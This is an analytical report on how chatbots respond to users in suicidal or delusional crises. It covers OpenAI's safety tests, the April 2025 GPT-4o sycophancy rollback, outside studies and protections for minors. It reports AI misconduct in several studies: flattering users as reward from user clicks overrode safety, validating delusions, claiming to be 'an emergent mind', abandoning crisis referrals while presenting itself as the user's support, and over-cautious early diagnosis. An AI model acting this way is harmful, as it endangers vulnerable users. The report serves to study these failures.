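| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

A model can pass these tests by giving a harmless answer without noticing any danger, so the figures aren't quite success rates for "identifying" requests about self-harm, as the Raines call them. The gap also doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because OpenAI deliberately chose harder conversations for the newer test and expected lower scores. Every model in the table did worse on it.

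GPT-4o's score on requests for instructions still fell by 26.5 percentage points, while the other three models' scores fell by 10 or less. Harder conversations therefore don't explain the whole drop, since other OpenAI models did much better on the same test. The score also doesn't show how often ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to such requests in daily use. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average traffic.

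The Raines allege that OpenAI concealed the flaw and admitted it only after they had sued. OpenAI had published the 73.5% figure three weeks before the suit, although a parent would have had to find it in a table in a technical report about other models. The charge is harder to answer for the 15 months before that, when GPT-4o was already in use. The Raines' case would be much stronger if OpenAI ran tests over many turns in that period and saw similar results. If it ran no such tests, that would greatly strengthen their complaint about inadequate testing.

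### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The training behind the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made ChatGPT less cautious, and users noticed within days, even in short conversations. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together these changes reduced the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

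Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of everyone else. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide, but a model can answer those well and still flatter a user who is making a terrible decision.

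OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Despite the experts' vague doubts, the company launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

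OpenAI began rolling out the flattering model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early reactions over the weekend and began the rollback on Monday. The model was in general use for about four days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company's account shows how user approval can weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding to loosen it. Suppose a user announces that they are cutting off their whole family. A chatbot could respond cautiously, with a question about what happened, or agreeably, with praise for their courage. Suppose the main reward signal, which covers safety and accuracy, gives the cautious reply 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.5, while the scores from users' clicks are 0.3 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the cautious reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.58, but if they count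 for 40%, the agreeable reply does, at 0.66 to 0.60.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Training now pushes the model towards the agreeable reply, even though nobody has rewritten a rule or lowered the reward for safety. Anyone who checked OpenAI's written rules would have found no sign of loosening.

Clicks are also a poor measure of harm that builds up slowly. A user rates each reply as it arrives and can't rate the effect of three months of replies. Someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may click thumbs-up every time. The amended complaint quotes a statement in which OpenAI conceded that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

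Afterwards the company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. It wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That helps to explain why the company gave so little weight to a few testers' unease.

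### The same messages after 0, 50 and 116 turns

The rollback removed the worst flattery but did not make GPT-4o safe in long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original release from May 2024, almost a year before the withdrawn update. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then tested five models with 12 messages about subjects such as stopping psychiatric medication or withdrawing from family. Each model received the same messages with no history, after the first 50 turns of the transcript, and after all 116, as if it had written the chatbot's side. Human raters who did not know which model they were reading scored the replies from 0 to 3.

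GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Its score for protective behaviour, such as expressing concern or suggesting outside help, fell from 0.71 to 0.15. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when given the full history. It flattered Lee only mildly but readily accepted his delusions as true, so a test for flattery, the fault that had embarrassed OpenAI in April, would have missed most of this behaviour.

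Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, with average risk scores of 0.26 and 0.12, became more protective as the history grew. They treated the earlier conversation as evidence that Lee was unwell, and often took responsibility for what the chatbot had said earlier so that the change of direction wouldn't feel like a betrayal. Gemini 3 Pro got worse with more history. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk score overall, but it already scored 1.65 with no history, so the length of the conversation can't be the main reason.

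The experiment used one fictional user and usually collected one reply from each model for each message and length of history. It had no long, harmless conversation for comparison, so it measures the effect of a delusional history and can't isolate the effect of length. It does show that models don't necessarily become less safe as a conversation goes on, so OpenAI's word "degrade" describes only particular models.

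### Other simulated delusions

Broader studies are less tightly controlled. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 scenarios of 12 turns each and found that all of them tended to perpetuate delusions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 scored highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI.

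In that study another language model played the user, with the aim of provoking a failure, so the later messages may simply have been harder to answer. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of the replies, their ratings correlated only moderately with one another (0.41) and slightly better with the automated judge's (0.49). But simulated healthy users with the same aims drew far less concerning behaviour, which supports the researchers' view that warmth and validation, which suit most people, do harm when they reinforce a particular illness.

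Sterna and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, without adapting them to the models' replies. In the messages, a stressed and isolated man's odd experiences turn into psychotic beliefs, some of them about the AI itself. Four psychology students rated each reply. GPT-4o did not clearly treat the situation as a possible mental health problem until day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 but never advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not do so at any point in the 30 days. Models that had not recognised the illness mostly gave explanations, as though the man were asking ordinary questions about technology.

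Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on day 3 and told the man almost every day after that to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the early messages were only mildly strange. A chatbot that diagnoses a tired, suspicious user after three messages may drive away somebody who just slept badly, which is the long-conversation version of a false refusal.

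Rankings in such tests depend heavily on the simulated person. Claude Sonnet 4, which never recognised the illness in Sterna's script, also did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test where another model plays someone overeager to find hidden truths. But it did quite well with a different set of characters in *AI Induced Psychosis*, a study from August 2025.

Most researchers also test models through a programming interface, where the models can behave differently than in the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One rater said GPT-4o grew increasingly sycophantic through the programming interface, and another saw no protective behaviour from it in the app. GPT-5 was better but inconsistent. One rater said that in the app it "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

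### When a suicidal user refuses help

Tests of conversations about suicide have found a similar gap between a chatbot's first reply and its later ones. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The user then declined outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times.

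Every chatbot passed the part that a single-turn test would cover, with 99.7% of conversations including a referral to outside help in the first reply. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of ten possible refusals by the user, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries, but when the user said they would rather keep talking to it, it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

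The chatbots can't simply be ranked from safe to unsafe. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Suicide prevention courses teach volunteers to find out why a person doesn't want help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about that. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so their most worrying result may be that the newer version gave up sooner in all five cases where they could compare two versions of a chatbot. In OpenAI's two product lines, persistence fell by about half.

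The previous study's script used the same refusals for everyone and gave the user no age. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. Its design comes closest to isolating the effect of the user's behaviour. The researchers ran a conversation until the chatbot set a limit, then copied it and changed only the teenager's attitude, so that the teenager accepted the limit in one copy and pushed back in another. When the teenager pushed back, failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots.

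Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied. That fell to 24.9% when a system prompt gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and avoid emotional dependence. Failures that involved emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. The prompt seems to have changed how the chatbots talked to users much more than their ability to notice danger.

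## How did chatbots' responses to users in crisis change, and did they improve?

In the year after the Raines sued, OpenAI changed both how ChatGPT detects that a user is in crisis and what it writes in response. ChatGPT's answers improved on most of the company's own tests. Results from outside tests are more mixed, mainly because their standards for a good answer differ from OpenAI's and from one another's.

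### What OpenAI changed for all users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes four changes in place by late October 2025. The company added two more in May 2026. One is the safety summary, a note that carries warning signs from one chat to later ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the other, which lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert.

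| Change | What triggers it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to a different model (2025) | Suicide, self-harm, psychosis, mania or emotional attachment comes up in a chat with an older model | A reply from a newer model |
| Retrained default model (3 October 2025) | Nothing: it answers everyone who hasn't chosen another model | More effort to calm the user and point them to people who can help |
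| Wider hotline referrals (2025) | Signs of crisis, or a request for self-harm instructions | Details of a local crisis line |
| Break reminders (2025) | A long session | A suggestion to take a break |
| Trusted Contact (May 2026) | Talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, if the user has signed up | A warning that ChatGPT may alert the chosen person |
| Safety summaries (May 2026) | Serious warning signs in an earlier chat | A more careful reply |

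Routing protects people who prefer an older model, and DIGIT lists the subjects that trigger it. But the safest model for one problem may be a poor choice for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the retrained default model with a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. In hard conversations about self-harm instructions, 97.9% of the reasoning version's answers were acceptable, compared with 94.3% of the default model's. When users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the rates were 46.6% for the reasoning version and 94.4% for the default model.

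To use Trusted Contact, an adult names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring later finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, OpenAI tells the contact in a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. The message includes nothing from the chat itself.

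The feature partly fills a gap in the February 2025 rules, under which ChatGPT had to keep listening but couldn't alert anyone else. Parents of linked teenage accounts could already receive alerts. The human review should prevent many false alarms. However, the feature only helps people who set it up before a crisis and don't remove the contact during one, and an hour is a long time for somebody in immediate danger.

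In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching a problem in which a user's disclosure in one chat might have no effect on the next. For example, a user might write that they don't want to live, then open a new chat and ask for help putting their affairs in order, which is an ordinary request by itself. OpenAI now addresses this with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about such disclosures written by a separate model. It keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

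In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, these notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal in later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

### The October 2025 results

OpenAI estimates that its models gave 65% fewer non-compliant answers about suicide and self-harm after the changes of 2025. The estimate comes from real users' conversations, and the baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

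An answer is compliant if it fully meets OpenAI's "taxonomies", detailed guides to what good and bad answers look like in each kind of sensitive conversation. Outside experts reviewed the guides. A non-compliant answer isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may only have left out something the guide asks for. OpenAI used the guides to train the model, so the 65% measures how well the model learned the company's idea of a good answer, not whether users were safer afterwards.

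OpenAI did not publish the rate of non-compliant answers before or after the changes, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Measuring either rate is hard because the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose 500 messages in a million concern suicidal thoughts, and a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,450 messages, and fewer than a third would be relevant. (The 500 is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the detector's error rates are invented.) A small change in the detector could therefore shift the measured rate even if ChatGPT's answers stayed the same.

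The 52% fall in undesired answers that clinicians found is relative to a different baseline, GPT-4o, and is based on ratings of 630 answers about suicide and self-harm. Across all the topics they rated, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, compared with the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses. So another clinician would have accepted some of the answers counted as failures and rejected some of those counted as successes.

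OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The October model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the August model, so failures fell by about 60%. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations, and it reported more than 95% reliability on a separate set of these.

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, as it did for its earlier hard tests, so these aren't everyday success rates. Many of the conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from older models, which the tested model has to recover from.

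Language models graded the automated tests, and their scores may be too high. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* compared chatbots' and expert suicidologists' ratings of the same replies to suicidal people. GPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did, although its ratings correlated closely with theirs (0.93). If OpenAI's graders also overrate replies, 91% is too high, but the improvement from 77% could still be about right.

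Part of the improvement is less certain because OpenAI published two sets of scores for the same two models within about two weeks. The October scores are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the November scores are in the GPT-5.1 report.

| Hard conversations, share of acceptable answers | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm, October figures | 87.4% | 93.3% |
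| Intent to self-harm, November figures | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Requests for instructions, October figures | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Requests for instructions, November figures | 85.8% | 94.3% |

On requests for instructions, the model improved by almost the same amount in both sets. In conversations about the user's own intent, it improved by nearly six points in one set and not at all in the other. OpenAI warns that its tests change over time, which may explain the difference, but the evidence that the model responds better to people who say they want to hurt themselves is still weaker than the evidence that it handles requests for instructions better.

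### Later models, including a step backwards

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its work on gradually emerging danger had increased safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

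OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report published on 6 August, includes a test in which a simulated user adapts to the chatbot's replies. On self-harm, 16.1% of the messages from the first GPT-5.5 Instant were unacceptable. After an update in June, the share fell to 3.3%. It was 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced the updated model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August. On fixed conversations about self-harm, Sol and the updated GPT-5.5 Instant did about equally well.

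OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed. But such a trial could easily miss a real increase. In its GPT-5.1 report, OpenAI had explained that these trials are fairly small and that bad answers in sensitive conversations are very rare, so the estimates have wide error bars. However, OpenAI runs the tests that showed the drop without the product's other safeguards, so some of the bad messages might never have reached a user.

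OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model did significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. It also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests, so both kinds of error seem to have fallen.

### The campaign group that found GPT-5 worse

About two weeks before OpenAI published its October results, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, reported that GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o. The group sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o. It also continued risky conversations 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

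Under OpenAI's written rules, ChatGPT should continue the conversation, so the 99% figure is not necessarily a sign of failure. A reply that refuses to give dangerous information and offers to keep talking meets OpenAI's standard but still counts against ChatGPT on this measure. The higher number of harmful answers is harder to defend. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH blamed safe completion, the method of giving as much help as is safe, and argued that it prevents harm less well than the old refusals did. This is plausible, because a partial answer gives the model more chances to include something harmful than a flat refusal does.

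CCDH published only 11 days after the retrained model went live, so it probably tested the August version. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenAI scored the August version higher than GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, at 80.5% to 73.5%, although the figures come from separate reports. The choice of prompts and the definition of harm must account for much of the disagreement.

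A later test of the same subjects also contradicts OpenAI's results. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12% of prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than its predecessor on self-harm. The paper also reports a rate of 0.4% for Ash, a mental health chatbot, but it seems to come from Ash's developers, so that comparison needs caution. They would have no obvious reason, though, to rank GPT-5.1 below GPT-5.

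### Thirty questions, each asked 100 times

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues ran the largest recent test of single questions, reported in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, each question 100 times in the public app and 100 times through the programming interface that other companies use to build products. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

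The apps answered the most dangerous questions directly 4.6% of the time. Of those 138 direct answers, Gemini gave 86, ChatGPT 35, Grok 16, Meta's Llama 1 and Claude none. Nearly all were answers to the same question. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that an earlier study put the same 30 questions to older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all three declined the most dangerous ones. On this narrow measure, ChatGPT and Gemini may have become slightly less strict.

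The rate was 24.8% through the programming interface. Claude, which had the best record in the app, answered almost half of the most dangerous questions through the interface. Its caution in the app must therefore come largely from safeguards around the model, and a company that builds on Claude has to supply its own. ChatGPT was more cautious through the interface, where it gave one direct answer, compared with 35 in the app. Cantor and colleagues can't explain the difference, partly because OpenAI doesn't publish the app's system prompt.

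Grok's low overall rate of direct answers makes it look more careful than it was, because a direct answer can be the right one. When a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, a direct answer usually encouraged them to seek help and gave a crisis number, while an indirect one was a refusal or a bare referral. The other four apps answered this question directly at least 90 times out of 100, while Grok's app never did.

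### The other companies' chatbots

Anthropic has made comparable changes to Claude and offers users free crisis helplines and a safety plan, with a worldwide directory run by the company ThroughLine. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and that it "holds firm even when users push back". This seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a referral after the user declined it. One possible explanation is that the app can keep showing a helpline after the model has stopped mentioning it. Nepal and colleagues also tested a later model.

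The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists company documents including Google's guide for parents and Meta's approach to teenagers, both of which are about minors. Outside tests are better evidence of how Google's and Character.AI's chatbots behave with adults.

The broadest such test is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI. It covered 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public chatbot apps between May and July 2026. A language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. Another model counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the situation was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people.

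| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |

Character.AI's worst result came from the character called Therapist, the one a person in distress might most reasonably choose. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them, so its main problem was how it responded after recognising the danger. Its rate of harmful behaviour rose from 65% when the user had suicidal thoughts to 100% when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0% between the same two situations, which suggests that it responds best when the danger is explicit.

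In Liao and colleagues' tests, even the two best chatbots did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations. By contrast, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found the leading models close to perfect. It tested 33 models on 200 simulated patients, some of whom were suicidal and some not at risk. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. *K-Bench* scores each conversation against a long list of skills, so one bad sentence lowers a model's score only slightly, whereas Liao and colleagues flag a conversation for a single harmful reply.

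The models did much worse at asking patients about the danger they were in, with an average of 79.9 and a range from 22.1 to 93.1. How much that matters again depends on the scoring criteria. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts a chatbot's failure to clarify a possible suicide risk in its most serious category, "high potential for harm". A sympathetic reply that gives a crisis number but asks no questions would fail by that standard but pass a test that only checks for a referral.

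## What was changed for minors, by companies and by law?

OpenAI lets adults decide whether anyone is told about a crisis, but companies and legislators have been more willing to make such decisions for teenagers. Since September 2025 they have introduced alerts to parents, automatic age estimates and separate rules for under-18s, and Character.AI has stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters. The main weakness of these measures is that nearly all of them depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor.

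### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent or teenager sends an invitation, and their accounts are linked once the other person accepts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The parent can then change the teenager's settings from their own account. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent, so two parents who live apart can't both link to the same teenager.

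Linking turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings as they stood in autumn 2026, including these:

| Setting | At first | What a parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content filter | On | Turn it off |
| Saved memories | On, except in some regions | Stop ChatGPT from using stored personal details |
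| Use of chats to improve models | On | Opt out |
| Voice and image generation | On | Remove either one |
| Study mode | Off | Make new chats start with guiding questions instead of answers |
| Quiet hours | Off | Block ChatGPT at set times |
| Safety alerts | On | Choose how they arrive |

Most of these settings are permissive by default. A parent who links the accounts and does nothing else gets the filter and the alerts, but ChatGPT still saves personal details and is available at any hour. The Raines blame the memory feature, among others, for their son's dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a teenager who stays in one very long chat, where safeguards have been least reliable, may keep the old settings.

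Automated systems look for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reviews anything they flag. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted at launch that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this was better than staying silent. It was still working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

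An alert briefly describes the type of concern and suggests where to find support. It contains nothing from the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript. Parents can't read chats or watch activity as it happens. During 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to signs of disordered eating and to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alerts about eating cover only ordinary chats, not Work or Codex, the parts of ChatGPT that carry out tasks and write code.

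### Estimating who is under 18

Parental controls don't protect teenagers whose parents haven't set them up. To reach those teenagers, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

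ChatGPT keeps the account open but applies its teenage restrictions if the system estimates that the user is under 18, or if OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age. These restrictions cover roughly the same content as the filter on linked accounts, and OpenAI's January list also includes depictions of self-harm. Estimates can change, so somebody who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one.

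An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company, by submitting a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

Neither of these OpenAI pages gives an error rate. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. About 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million of them a week could have had adult settings. The real number may be lower, because OpenAI protects users who say they are under 18 without having to predict their age, and the system may have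 improved since.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults also ended up in the teenage version, and that some resented having to prove their age. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users under 18 and 800 million adults, and the system misses 12% of the minors and misjudges 5% of the adults. It would restrict 88 million minors, but also 40 million adults. (The number of adults and the 5% are invented.) OpenAI could catch more minors by restricting users on weaker evidence, but then more adults would have to show their faces to Persona. As with refusals, OpenAI will also hear far more from wrongly restricted adults than from teenagers who have the adult version by mistake.

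### Different rules for teenagers

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The strongest is to put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI had made intellectual freedom a goal for everyone in the February 2025 revision, and the safety commitment gave it a written reason to weigh that goal less for minors. The other three commitments are to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect.

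The principles call for extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, drugs and disordered eating. They also cover requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, which addresses the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his thoughts from his family.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate product built around these rules. Users get it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tighter rules on companionship, under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The product also gives more frequent break reminders, warns teenagers before they upload a private image, and prompts them to work through homework instead of copying an answer.

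Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) contrasts this with a more basic objection, that minors should not form relationships with AI systems at all. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in 2025 that social AI companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". His organisation found that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argues that without a safe product teenagers will "go to a less safe model experience".

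Jonas is probably right about some of them, since chatbots are free and easy to find. But her argument supports giving teenagers access to a chatbot that helps with chemistry far more than access to one that acts as a confidant. OpenAI concedes part of Steyer's point in its August rules, which make ChatGPT less like a friend.

Fox News reported that many experts thought the under-18 rules should be judged by how they work in practice. SAFE-Teen, a study by Mock and colleagues that simulated teenage users, suggests that separate rules can make a chatbot less clingy without making it much better at recognizing when a teenager is in danger. OpenAI has begun to include under-18 tests in its system cards, on subjects including self-harm and eating disorders, so outsiders will at least be able to compare its models with one another.

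### Character.AI's ban and Meta's internal rules

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, in which a user talks with a character for as long as they like. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. The company said regulators' questions and recent news reports had influenced its decision. It enforced the ban with its own age estimates, backed by outside services including Persona.

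A ban has one large advantage over a teenage version because it doesn't rely on the model to detect danger late in a long conversation. But a ban, unlike a filter, means that a lonely teenager who has grown attached to a character loses it within weeks. The gradual reduction was presumably meant to soften this. Any minor whom the age check misses still gets the adult service, which behaved harmfully in most of the conversations that Liao and colleagues ran in 2026.

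Jonas claims that teenagers who lose one chatbot move to a worse one. A study of where Character.AI's teenage users went after the ban could test this, but nobody seems to have published one.

Meta had a different problem, because its written rules permitted the harmful behaviour. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

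Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. But Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. A Meta chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could therefore have been following Meta's rules, whereas GPT-4o was breaking OpenAI's rules when it flattered users in April 2025.

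Deleting such a rule is necessary, but it doesn't change a model already trained under it. The company must also retrain the model or add another safeguard. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta announced temporary safeguards, saying it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm with minors, and keep minors away from user-made chatbots designed for sexual roleplay.

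In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see which topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. Parents would learn more than OpenAI tells them, but would not see the conversations themselves. In January 2026, before releasing those controls, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

### How the measures work in practice

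Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's parental controls in October 2025, soon after they launched. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he used a linked test account to talk about self-harm, the alert reached him roughly a day later, which is far too late for a parent whose child is in immediate danger. A single test can't show how long alerts usually take, and OpenAI may have sped up its reviews since.

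BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* also mentions many reports of late or missing alerts. BrightCanary sells software for monitoring children's phones, so it benefits if parents distrust ChatGPT's free controls. The guide's complaint that OpenAI relies entirely on the age users give has been out of date since January 2026.

Take-up may be a bigger problem than reliability. OpenAI's launch post and help page don't say how many families have linked their accounts. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. ChatGPT's rate could be higher, since the Raine case made many parents aware of the danger, but it would have to be about 12 times Snapchat's to reach a quarter of teenagers. The parents who sign up are also likely to be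 those who already pay close attention.

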